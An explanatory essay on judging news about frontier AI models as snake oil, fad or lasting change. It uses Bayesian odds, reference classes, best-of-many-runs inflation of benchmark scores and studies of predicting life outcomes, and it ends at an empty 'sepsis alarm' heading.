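# Telling false claims, fads and lasting change apart in news about frontier AI models

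## What the three words mean, and why one thing can be all three

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, so a model stops being one when better models arrive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all build them, and the ones most people have encountered are those behind ChatGPT. News about these models comes from company posts, journalism and social media. People tend to label each item snake oil, a fad or transformative, and then argue as though only one of those words could apply.

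News about frontier AI also constantly mentions harnesses and agents. A model on its own turns an input into an output and stops. A harness is the software developers put around a model to give it tools, memory, instructions and retries. An agent is a model in a harness that carries out a task over many steps without a person prompting it at each one. For example, it might read a bug report, open the files, edit them, run the tests and try again when they fail. An agent's results therefore depend on both the model and the harness. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote in a trial of open-ended AI research. The researchers plan to repeat the trial with better models and better "scaffolds" (harnesses), because an improvement in either could change the result.

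### The definitions

Hype means claims or expectations that go beyond the evidence for them, whether or not the thing itself is valuable. Usage varies a good deal, and the meanings in *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, include plain enthusiasm, performance claims without rigorous support, and a collective state of anticipation.

In June 2016 the Washington Post ran a headline about Stanford researchers "stunned" by a stem cell experiment that had helped a stroke patient walk. The trial was designed to check safety and had eighteen patients and no comparison group, so it could not show that the cells caused anyone's recovery. Six of the patients had serious adverse effects. The article mentioned the trial's size and purpose, but readers without a background in clinical trials would still infer more than the data could support. Intemann (2020), in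 *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, uses the case to argue that hype is inappropriate exaggeration, which requires neither a false statement nor an intention to deceive.

Intemann also points out that virtually all scientific claims go beyond the existing evidence, since they generalise and predict. Some excess is therefore normal, and calling a particular claim hype requires a judgement about who is listening and what they will do with it. Intemann uses the word only for exaggeration of the good side. The broader definition also covers exaggeration of the bad side, since "these models are useless" can go beyond its evidence as easily as "these models will cure everything".

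Some of the exaggeration about AI comes from vocabulary. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), words like "think", "reason" and "understand" invite audiences to infer abilities that exceed what the systems implement. The warning is fair, but the choice of verb is weak evidence for or against an ability, so finding out whether a given system has it still requires testing the system.

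Snake oil is a product that does not work as advertised and probably cannot. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, applies this definition to AI in *‘AI Snake Oil’*, a Princeton Engineering interview about the book he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. The original was Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment, sold from the 1880s or 1890s as a remedy for rheumatism, toothache, partial paralysis and reptile bites. According to Hastings's *The Original Snake Oil Salesman*, the US authorities charged Stanley in 1916 after tests found light mineral oil, about one per cent fatty oil (probably beef), some capsicum and possibly traces of camphor and turpentine. He was fined $20. Kapoor's modern example is hiring software whose sellers say it can predict a candidate's job performance from a 30-second video.

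The two halves of the definition need different support. A test can show that a product "does not work as advertised", but "cannot" needs an argument for why no improvement would help. The authors' own wording varies on this point. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes the book's version, "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised", while the authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes applications that "do not (and perhaps cannot) work". The "perhaps" is worth keeping because, as Kapoor points out, people once thought spellcheck was an intractable problem.

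A good argument that AI cannot do something rests on a limit that a better model would not remove. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give an example in *AI Snake Oil*, about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Three defendants have the same age, number of past offences and family history, but one is deeply remorseful, another was arrested by mistake, and the third intends to reoffend. The software gives all three the same score because nothing in its data separates them. A frontier model given the same data could not tell them apart either.

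Narayanan's definition doesn't mention intent, so a sincere founder can sell snake oil, and accusing that founder of fraud requires further proof. Everyday usage is looser and harsher. Smithsonian magazine's *How Snake Oil Became a Symbol of Fraud and Deception* applies the term to almost anything "deceptively branded" as a solution.

A fad is a temporary rise in attention or use, caused mainly by other people's attention or use. Sora, OpenAI's video app, is a clear recent example. It launched in September 2025 and let people put themselves into short AI-generated clips. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that it topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* cites estimates from the analytics firm Appfigures of about 3.3 million downloads in November and 1.1 million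 in February. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app.

The figures show that use of Sora declined. I infer that people had used it because others did, which is reasonable for an app built around a feed of other people's clips. The closure is weaker evidence of a fad than the decline in use, because OpenAI had other reasons to close it. Computing power was scarce, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* put Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day.

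Transformative describes a technology that lastingly changes how much of the economy or society works. Electricity is the standard example. It is also a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. The Centre for Future Generations found that some writers use "transformative" for the reorganisation of a few industries, while others reserve it for a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It settled on "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Because definitions vary this much, two people can agree on the facts about AI in 2026 and still disagree about whether it is transformative.

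### Why a verdict on "AI" goes wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor open their book with a world that has no words for cars, buses, bikes or spacecraft, only "vehicle". People there argue heatedly about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When engineers make a breakthrough in rocketry, the news reports that vehicles have got faster, and customers call their dealers to ask when the new models will arrive. Fraudsters do well because buyers can't tell which advances apply to the vehicle on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor write that this description fits our own world pretty well if "vehicle" is replaced with "artificial intelligence".

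Their main example is the difference between generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, and predictive AI, which scores people on what they will do. In 2024 they called generative AI's progress "genuine and remarkable" and said that predictive AI often does not work at all. One predictive system they describe estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care in seventeen days. On the seventeenth day she was in severe pain and could not push a walker, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. A single answer to whether "AI" works would have to cover both a chatbot and that system, and would describe neither accurately.

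Narrower labels help only somewhat, because a single field can contain both extremes. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, Kapoor gave the example of social media moderation. Software is good at detecting nudity or a particular hate symbol in an image, but better detection does not settle what speech a platform ought to accept, which is a dispute about values. Kapoor added that executives sometimes make one blanket statement about both.

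Since the book came out, frontier models have made the distinction between generative and predictive AI less clear, because a general-purpose model will produce a hiring score if a company asks for one. That makes the vehicle problem worse, because the seller can now truthfully say that the product runs on one of the best models in the world, even though the 30-second video may still not contain the information the score is supposed to reflect.

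### A claim, a crowd and a technology

"Snake oil" is a judgment about whether a seller's claim about a product is true, which a test can often answer within weeks. "Fad" describes how a crowd behaves over time. Judging that means watching how many people use the thing, why they came and whether they stay, which takes months at least. "Transformative" describes a technology's lasting effect on everything around it, which can take decades to see. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate AI methods, the applications people build with them, and adoption, and argue that the three move at different speeds.

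The three words describe different things, so a judgment about one doesn't settle the others. A false claim can keep attracting buyers for a long time, as when Stanley sold a worthless liniment for more than two decades. Sora made the videos it promised but still lost users, so a loss of users doesn't show that a claim was false. Sora's decline also didn't end AI video. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reported that the rival app Kling averaged 7.8 million monthly users in March, against 4.7 million for Sora.

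| Combination | Example | How the verdicts come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Working product, fad | Sora's app, up to March 2026 | It made the clips as promised; downloads fell by two thirds in three months |
| False claim, technology that matters | Theranos and blood testing | The company fabricated what its one-drop device could do; laboratory blood tests remain basic to medicine |
| Real advance, also oversold | Generative AI in 2024 | Narayanan and Kapoor found remarkable progress, immature products and a great deal of hype, all at once |
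| Fraud that few adopted | Nikola's trucks | A promotional film showed a truck rolling downhill as if under power; the company built about 600 trucks in ten years |

Nikola shows why we also need to say which crowd we mean. Over reports in *Why Scams Succeed and Cures Fail* that the company planned to build 35,000 to 50,000 trucks a year by 2023. Hardly anyone ever drove one, but investors briefly valued Nikola above Ford in 2020. Five years later it filed for bankruptcy. The truck never had enough users to be a fad, though the shares may well have been one among investors.

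All three words can also fit a single launch. Suppose a company claims its new agent can prepare an accurate tax return from a short chat, with no receipts. The claim is false, because the agent needs the figures in the receipts. A million people try it in the first month, mostly because everyone they follow is posting about it, and a few months later nearly all have stopped using it. Other firms connect the underlying technique to real accounts, and within fifteen years most offices depend on it. The company's claim was snake oil, the rush of users was a fad, and the technique was transformative.

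The verdicts do influence one another in practice. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes hype as driving investment that sometimes leads to breakthroughs but often does not. Hype can also leave a field short of money afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the "AI winters", periods when research funding dried up, to useful applications falling short of the hype.

In a study by Over, 327 people rated the "hype" and "value" of 185 items, from vegetables to Bitcoin, and the two ratings had a weak correlation of 0.23. Over uses "hype" to mean excitement, though, and the study measured public opinion of things that were already famous. The result is some evidence that excitement is only a weak sign of value, but the 0.23 figure can't be applied to AI products.

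None of this covers whether a thing is good for people. The authors' newsletter gives face recognition in mass surveillance as an example of AI that does harm even if it works well. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*, a hostile review of the book, argues that who controls a system, and for what purpose, matters more than sorting working products from broken ones. That may be true, but anyone arguing about control still needs to know what the system can do.

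### Whether "all three" is an evasion

The obvious objection to saying "it's partly hype and partly real" is that no outcome could prove it wrong. The speaker can point to the first half if AI companies collapse and to the second if AI remakes the economy. Narayanan's remark in the Princeton interview that "there is something to both of these narratives" would be open to this objection if Narayanan had said nothing more.

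The complaint is right about the bare slogan, but it fails once each verdict names its object, carries a date and comes with a statement of what would show it wrong. For the hiring software, the verdict "This product, as sold in 2024, is snake oil" would be wrong if the vendor published the scores it gave applicants before hiring, and those scores predicted how well the people hired later did the job. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the companies had released no verifiable evidence of this kind. One good study could overturn their verdict.

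The record supports the claim that "Sora's app was a fad as of March 2026", and the date makes clear which Sora the claim covers. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI meant to bring Sora back. If a revived app won and kept a large audience, the judgement on the first surge would still stand, and the new product would need a separate judgement based on its own figures.

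"Transformative" is the hardest of the three to pin down. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology". This doesn't contradict *AI Snake Oil*, which Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, because the book's harshest criticism was of predictive products and the new statement concerns advanced AI as a whole. But the new statement has no deadline. The 2025 essay is better because it gives a timescale of decades and offers predictions meant to show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. A testable version might say that by 2040 most sectors will have reorganised some of their main work around these models. It would be wrong if use had stayed confined to software and a few office tasks. People could still dispute the year or the threshold.

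### Which evidence bears on which verdict

Tests of products on sale are the most direct evidence about snake oil, because they compare what the buyer gets with what the seller promised. Company showcases and announced discoveries can show that a system did something at least once. That refutes the claim that the system can't do it, but is far from enough to show that customers will get the same result on an ordinary day. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are evidence about what a model can do, but they don't measure how the crowd behaves.

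Researchers can test claims that a tool is useful with randomised controlled trials and records of real work. The trials assign people or tasks by chance to use the tool or not, so that researchers can attribute any difference in results to the tool. Together, the trials and records also give an early, local hint of lasting effect. The evidence for identifying fads is adoption and, above all, retention, the share of new users still using a product after a stated time. Readers cannot tell a fad from the first months of a lasting habit by download counts alone.

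Productivity statistics help show whether a technology is "transformative", but they lag because firms need years to reorganise around it. Profits are evidence that customers pay more than a service costs to run. Share prices and investment totals mostly reflect what investors expect, so they are evidence about crowds as much as about technology, as Nikola's share price was. The value of a forecast about lasting effects depends on the forecaster's record and on whether the forecast is precise enough to be proved wrong.

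## How far a claim should change your mind

Bayes' rule is a formula from probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is useful for reading AI news because two reports that both seem to support a claim can deserve very different weights.

### The odds calculation

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 therefore has a 7 in 12 chance of winning, to borrow an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

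posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's new agent can fix most bugs in large programs without help. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Then the company announces that the agent can do this. The company would very probably announce it if it were true, so the reader puts that probability at 0.9. The reader puts the probability of the announcement at 0.5 if the claim is false, because the staff may have tried the agent only on easy bugs, or counted a bug as fixed when the fix broke something else. The likelihood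 ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the new odds are 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45. That is a probability of 0.45/(1 + 0.45), or about 31%.

Now an outside laboratory tries the agent on bugs the company has never seen, and it works. The reader gives this result a probability of 0.8 if the claim is true, because a real ability sometimes fails to show up in someone else's set-up. If the claim is false, the result would be a fluke, with a probability of perhaps 0.05. The ratio is 16, so the odds rise to 0.45 × 16 = 7.2, a probability of about 88%.

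Of 1,000 claims like this one, 200 are true and 800 are false. Companies announce 180 of the true ones and 400 of the false ones, so 31% of the announced claims are true. Outside laboratories then confirm 144 of those 180 true claims and 20 of those 400 false ones, so 88% of the 164 confirmed claims are true.

Deborah Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025) reproduces a scale, adapted from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, for describing these ratios in words. A ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, and one between 10 and 30 is "strong". The company's announcement falls in the "anecdotal" band. If the outside test had failed, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, and the reader's confidence would have dropped to about 9%, well below the starting point.

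Multiplying the ratios like this works only if each one takes the earlier evidence into account. If the laboratory had reused the company's own bugs and scoring script, a mistake in the script would have affected both results. The chance of a false confirmation might then be 0.5 instead of 0.05, and the reader's probability would end at about 42%. For the same reason, ten news stories that paraphrase one press release add almost no evidence beyond the release itself.

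The reader made these numbers up, so it is useful to change them and see what happens. Someone who began at 5% would reach 60% after both pieces of evidence, and someone who began at 50% would reach 97%. They still disagree, but both think the claim is more likely true than false. The announcement alone would have left them at 9% and 64%. The Stanford Encyclopedia also notes that people who disagree about a claim can often agree on how strongly it predicts the evidence, which narrows the argument to the starting odds.

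### Choosing a reference class

People usually set the starting odds by finding a reference class, a group of similar past cases, and asking how often the thing happened in them. The choice of class can matter a great deal, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. J. Doe is a randomly chosen American who was alive on 1 January 2000. About 0.87% of all Americans died that year, so the odds that Doe died are roughly 1 to 114. Among Americans aged 75 or over, the figure was 8.2%, or odds of about 1 to 11. Both figures are correct, but anyone who knows that Doe is 80 should use the narrower class, because age affects the risk of dying.

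Claims about AI rarely fit so neatly inside one another. Suppose a company promises that within a year its agent will do a firm's month-end accounts with nobody checking. You could reasonably class this with executives' promises that full automation of some job is close. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) gives examples from self-driving. Elon Musk called it an almost solved problem in 2015, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2017 that the industry could achieve it "right now". You could also reasonably class the accounting promise with predictions that a model will soon manage a task whose results a computer can check, since software can at least check that the books balance.

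Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten promises in the automation class came true on time, and one in two in the checkable-task class. A successful pilot with a likelihood ratio of 4 would then raise the probability from 10% to 31% in the first class, or from 50% to 80% in the second. The two readers should argue about how much of the month-end work a computer can check, and how much needs judgement, such as deciding whether an odd invoice is fraudulent. If neither class is clearly better, it's more honest to give both answers than to pick one.

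A reference class should share the features that plausibly cause success or failure, and it should include forgotten cases. It also has to match the deadline in the claim. Musk and Huang were wrong about "almost" and "right now", but driverless taxis now carry passengers in some American cities. Their promises therefore count as failures when judging a claim about next year, but not when judging whether something will ever work.

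Sceptics choose reference classes too. In *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a policy brief for public service organisations, Coyne (2026) compares the excitement about AI with the internet boom of the late 1990s and warns against adopting AI too soon. But that boom is famous because it crashed, and a fair class would include every technology that attracted similar excitement, whether or not it crashed. The crash also hit share prices and companies while use of the internet kept growing, so the comparison is better evidence about the price of AI companies than about whether their models are useful.

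### One failure among millions

The likelihood ratio works the same way for bad news about a model. Suppose a model gives a badly wrong answer once in every 10,000 uses and receives 10 million queries a day. It fails 1,000 times a day, and millions of people may see a screenshot of one failure if it is funny enough. With the same number of queries, a model that fails once in every 100 uses fails 100,000 times a day. The probability of at least one viral failure is close to 1 for both models, so the likelihood ratio is also close to 1. The screenshot is almost no help in deciding which of the two models people are using.

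Viral successes are weak evidence for the same reason. If people try a model 10 million times a day and it does something astonishing once in 10,000 tries, it will astonish about 1,000 people a day, even if it is mediocre the rest of the time.

Measuring reliability requires counting uses as well as failures. A tester might give a model 1,000 queries, chosen at random from ordinary use, and find no bad failures. A model that fails badly once in 10,000 uses would pass this test about 90% of the time, while one that fails badly once in 100 uses would pass less than once in 20,000 attempts. A table of 1,000 results is therefore much better evidence of reliability than a screenshot of one failure.

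A single failure can still disprove a seller's promise that the model never makes a certain mistake. A failure that anyone can reproduce by typing the same question suggests a systematic fault. Even if the failure rate is low, 1,000 failures a day may be intolerable when the answers concern drug doses.

### The best of twenty runs

Readers see the results that somebody chose to report, and that choice can change what the results mean. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, gives a small example. A coin lands heads either two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker picked those three flips before seeing how they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, which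 brings the chance to 89%. If the speaker was listing every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is about 6%.

AI results raise the same problem because scores vary from run to run. Suppose the runs of a test have a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 2 points of the average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a company that reports the best of 20 runs will, on average, report a score about 3.7 points too high. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a reference page on the statistics of extremes, gives the formula, which puts the best of 20 about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. The best of 5 runs would be about 2.3 points too high and the best of 100 about 5 points, so the first few extra runs inflate the score the most.

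A reported score is much weaker evidence if it is the best of many runs. Suppose a rival model averages 70, a company reports a score of 73 for its new model, and the question is whether the new model averages 70 or 73. A single run reaches 73 or more half the time if the average is 73, and about 7% of the time if it is 70, so the likelihood ratio is about 7.5. With 20 runs, a model that averages 70 reaches 73 at least once about 75% of the time, and one that averages 73 almost always does, so the ratio falls to about 1.3. A reader who initially gave a 20% chance that the new model averages 73 should raise it to about 65% if the score came from a single run, but only to 25% if it was the best of 20.

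Real tries are often less independent than this. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) notes that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison platform before releasing the best. Variants of one model tend to succeed and fail together, so 27 of them inflate the top score less than 27 unrelated tries would. When a company doesn't disclose how many runs it did, it's sensible to assume it did more than one.

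People can also exaggerate by leaving things out. Intemann describes news coverage of platelet-rich plasma, a treatment that some elite athletes use for injuries. Most articles quoted athletes who said it had helped and left out that several clinical trials had failed to produce evidence of a benefit, though they didn't claim that scientists had shown it to work.

Intemann calls the pessimistic version alarmism. In 1995, news services reported that 60 million Americans on a type of blood pressure drug might have raised their risk of a heart attack by 60%. The reports left out that the risk was mainly to people who already had heart disease, and that the studies had used high doses of short-acting forms of the drug. Some patients stopped taking their medication.

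### Criteria fixed in advance

Selection can also happen after the results are in, when someone judges them. *We need more science in the judgment of AI* (Lampa, 2026) criticizes people on X who get excited over games that a frontier model has coded from a single prompt. Someone who asks for a racing game without deciding what would count as a failure will probably like whatever appears, because their expectations adapt to the result. Scientists call a related habit HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). Lampa accepts that playing with a model is a good way to find hypotheses, and objects only when people treat the play as a test.

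The remedy is to write down beforehand which tasks the model will get, how many attempts it has, what counts as success and who will judge. For the racing game, the model might have three attempts to produce a version in which the car steers, the walls stop it, the lap counter works and a second player can join. An organisation buying a tool can do the same. Coyne's brief suggests working out which measurements would show that the tool is effective and which benefits would offset its cost, and checking whether the organisation can run its own tests before committing.

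Lampa also attributes the impressive games more to the large amount of game code online, which models train on, than to any ability to produce something new. This is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of areas where models have done badly, such as the programming language Zig, and such examples are easy to collect afterwards. A better test would be to invent a game with unfamiliar rules, fix the criteria in advance, and compare the model's results on it with its results on a familiar game.

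Mayo gives a more exact account of when passing a test counts as evidence for a claim. The result must agree with the claim, and the method must be one that would very probably have given a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. Mayo calls such a test severe. The Texas marksman, who fires first and then draws a circle around the tightest cluster of bullet holes, meets only the first requirement. So does a medical researcher whose drug has failed in a trial and who then searches subgroups by age, sex and income until one seems to have benefited.

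A test can be severe for a modest claim but weak for a bolder one. In one of Mayo's examples, 100 measurements of water temperature average 152 degrees, and the standard error, the typical error in such an average, is 1 degree. The claim that the true temperature is above 150 degrees passes with a severity of about 0.98, because if it were false, at least about 98% of such samples would have given a lower average. For "above 151" the severity is 0.84, and for "above 153" it is only 0.16. Much of the exaggeration in AI announcements comes from companies that show fairly well that a model is better than the last one, then announce that it is far better.

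Mayo offers severity partly as a criticism of relying on likelihood ratios. A ratio calculated from the data alone is the same whether the researcher named the lucky subgroup in advance or found it after a long search. Many Bayesians defend this because they hold that once the data are in, the ratio contains all the evidence. Readers of AI news can mostly avoid the dispute because they don't have the full data. They know only that a company chose to publish a particular result, and the probability of that, if the claim is false, depends on how long the company searched. The 75% in the 20-run example takes the search into account.

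Mayo makes another criticism that does matter to readers, which is that a likelihood ratio compares only two possibilities and can be enormous just because one of them is silly. Seeing one white swan rules out "all swans are black" but not "90% of swans are white", so the ratio between them is infinite, yet the sighting gives little reason to prefer 90% to 80%. In the same way, nearly any demonstration looks conclusive if the only alternative is that the company faked everything. The 0.5 in the first example has to cover ordinary ways the claim could be wrong, such as easy tasks, test answers that leaked into the training data, or an employee who stepped in when the agent got stuck.

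Sceptics also need to set their criteria in advance. Someone who says that no model can do a certain task, then decides after a model does it that the task was never a real test, has changed the criteria to fit the result.

### Interested sources

Much of what people hear about frontier models comes from someone with something to gain. Developers sell the models, and rival firms want the same customers. Investors profit when shares rise or fall, depending on their bets. Critics sell books and newsletters.

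People with a stake in a claim are more likely to make it even if it is false, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. That is why the probability of the company's announcement was 0.5 if the claim was false. An engineer with no stake in the company might make the same false claim with a probability of only 0.1. The ratio would then be 9, and the reader's confidence in the claim would rise from 20% to 69%, compared with 31% after the company's announcement.

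People disagree about whether an interest can bring the ratio all the way down to 1, so that the claim is no evidence at all. *The Bottom Line* imagines two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and an arguer who works for whichever owner pays more. The arguer chooses the conclusion before looking at any evidence, so the conclusion shows only which owner paid more. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) replies that many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly, so a convincing case is still some evidence. This reply is strongest when outsiders can check the claim, because then a false one is hard to defend for long. A vague claim such as "this changes everything" is easy to argue for whether or not it is true, so there *The Bottom Line* is about right.

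Vested interests do lead to false claims. According to Thais, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition benchmark, to get better figures for its marketing. But the Read the Sequences essay warns that a reader could use "that argument was filtered" to dismiss any unwelcome evidence. The same goes for "they're only saying that to sell the model" and "they're only saying that to sell the book", which may be true but don't refute the claim.

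A claim is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. Suppose a developer reports that its new model is worse than the old one at some task. It might say this with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.01 if it were false. The ratio is 20, higher than for the outside laboratory's test. Narayanan and Kapoor's description of progress in generative AI as "genuine and remarkable" deserves extra weight for the same reason, since it appears in their book *AI Snake Oil*. But some apparent admissions also serve the speaker's interest, such as a company's warning that its model is dangerously capable, which also advertises the model's abilities.

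When sources have opposing interests, their biases can partly offset each other. Courts rely on this, since the prosecution and the defence each have a motive to present evidence that the other would leave out. Rival AI companies have a similar motive to find faults in each other's claims, and they have staff who know where to look. A company's concession that a competitor's model is better is therefore strong evidence. But the companies also share some interests. For example, they all benefit if investors believe that AI will transform the economy, so their agreement on that point adds little evidence.

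A speaker's record matters too. Intemann argues that hype damages trust even when nobody believes it, because it gives people good reason to doubt the speaker's honesty. A reader who has watched a company exaggerate three times should raise that 0.5 for its next announcement.

### How much evidence is enough

Intemann argues that whether a claim is probable enough to act on depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Acting on a claim is worthwhile on average if the odds that it is true are greater than the loss if it is false divided by the gain if it is true. After the company's announcement alone, the odds on the bug-fixing agent were 0.45. That is high enough for a programmer who would lose an afternoon by trying it and could save several weeks, but far too low for a firm that is thinking of dismissing its maintenance team. Even after the outside test raised the odds to 7.2, the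 firm should keep the team if being wrong would cost it eight times what being right would save.

Two of Intemann's cases show how much the stakes matter when evidence is limited. In 2020 several presidents promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 based on a few small studies. The two early ones each had fewer than forty patients, and neither was a randomised controlled trial. Patients with lupus then faced shortages of a drug they needed, some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments, and a few people overdosed. Patricia Hunt, a reproductive biologist, also had limited evidence when she warned the public about bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics. She had seen it damage the eggs of laboratory mice, and manufacturers were using it in baby bottles. Intemann thinks one could reasonably defend Hunt's warning, because babies were at risk of serious harm if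 it was right, while a false alarm would have led manufacturers to replace some plastic bottles unnecessarily.

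## Products tested against what their sellers promised

Researchers have done some of the most thorough tests of sellers' claims on software that predicts what will happen to particular people, such as whether a child will struggle at school or a patient will develop a deadly condition. Much of this work predates today's frontier models, so readers may want to ask which of its findings a better model could change.

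### Predicting children's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine and including interviews with parents and teachers, test results and observations of the home. For half of the families they also received six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades and perseverance, eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They had to predict those outcomes for the other families, whose results the organisers kept secret.

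The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the best scores as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A score of 0.19 means that the squared errors were 19% smaller than those from always guessing the average grade, so the typical error was only about 10% smaller.

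A model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and beat many of the other entries. An expert had chosen the variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome at age nine. The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, is also one of the study's many co-authors, so the study isn't independent support for the book's argument. However, the organisers scored every entry on the same hidden data, which left little room for anyone's opinions to affect the result.

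The organisers might have picked six unusually hard outcomes by chance. To check this, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, using up to 15,160 models for each (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, 2026). The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the winning model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a single-variable model was 0.01.

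Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), height (0.62) and household income (0.53). But the complicated methods added little even for these. The child's sex and height at age nine predicted height at fifteen about as well as the full procedure.

### What a better model could change

Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine-learning methods, and they call the performance of newer ones on this data an open question. There is an argument that newer models will run into the same problem. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error of any prediction into two parts:

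expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is how far the model's prediction is from the true average for those people. A better algorithm or more computing power can reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error, which depends only on which facts the data contain and which outcome the model has to predict.

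To find out where the irreducible error came from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades had surprised the best model. Bella had a happy childhood, but after the period covered by the teams' data, her father died, her mother became depressed, and she began to fail at school. Charles attended an online school and reported grades averaging 1.75 out of 4, against a prediction of 3.15. That term he had moved his schoolwork to the basement, where he played video games. At age nine, Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, and it didn't convey how violent their relationship was.

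Collecting more data has limited benefits. Following more children reduces only the learning error. Recording more facts about each child reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the model has more possible patterns to choose between and no more children to learn from. Even if all 12,942 variables were yes-or-no questions, there would be far more possible combinations of answers than people who have ever lived.

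A frontier model could reduce the learning error, because it has learned from far more writing about childhood than any team in 2017 could build into its entry. But it couldn't have known, when Bella was nine, that her father was going to die. We can't tell from the interviews how much of the total error was irreducible, because they covered only 40 families, and people looking back on a bad year at school can usually find a reason for it.

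*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some teams could use government records on the whole population, which gave them about 4 million people to learn from. The organisers used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and raises few false alarms. The best model for the government records scored 0.59. A language model that one team had adapted to the task scored 0.57, as did a transformer (the type of network that language models use) trained on people's life histories. Training on more than about 100,000 people barely improved performance.

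The best model trained on a much smaller survey made better predictions, scoring 0.76 after learning from 987 people. Part of the difference arose because a larger share of the people in the survey had children. The survey model was still more accurate when the organisers tested both models on the same people, mainly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have a child. A simple model using only that question scored 0.64, which beat most of the entries.

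Sivak and colleagues also simulated the role of luck in conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. They estimated that even a model with perfect knowledge of people's intentions would score 0.86 to 0.96, depending on the data and on how many births result from failed contraception. The best entries scored well below that, so biological luck explains only part of the shortfall, and the rest comes from missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck. The language model dates from 2024, so a current one might do somewhat better. But a seller who claims that a newer model has solved the problem should have to show it on people whose outcomes were not available to the model.

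Some evidence points the other way. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reached the result in its title using essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Essays contain information that surveys and government records lack, so new kinds of data could help more than new models do. Weak predictions can also be better than the decisions people make without them. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a model's could cut pretrial detention by 40% with no increase in crime. A trial in working courts would be stronger evidence.

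### The sepsis alarm

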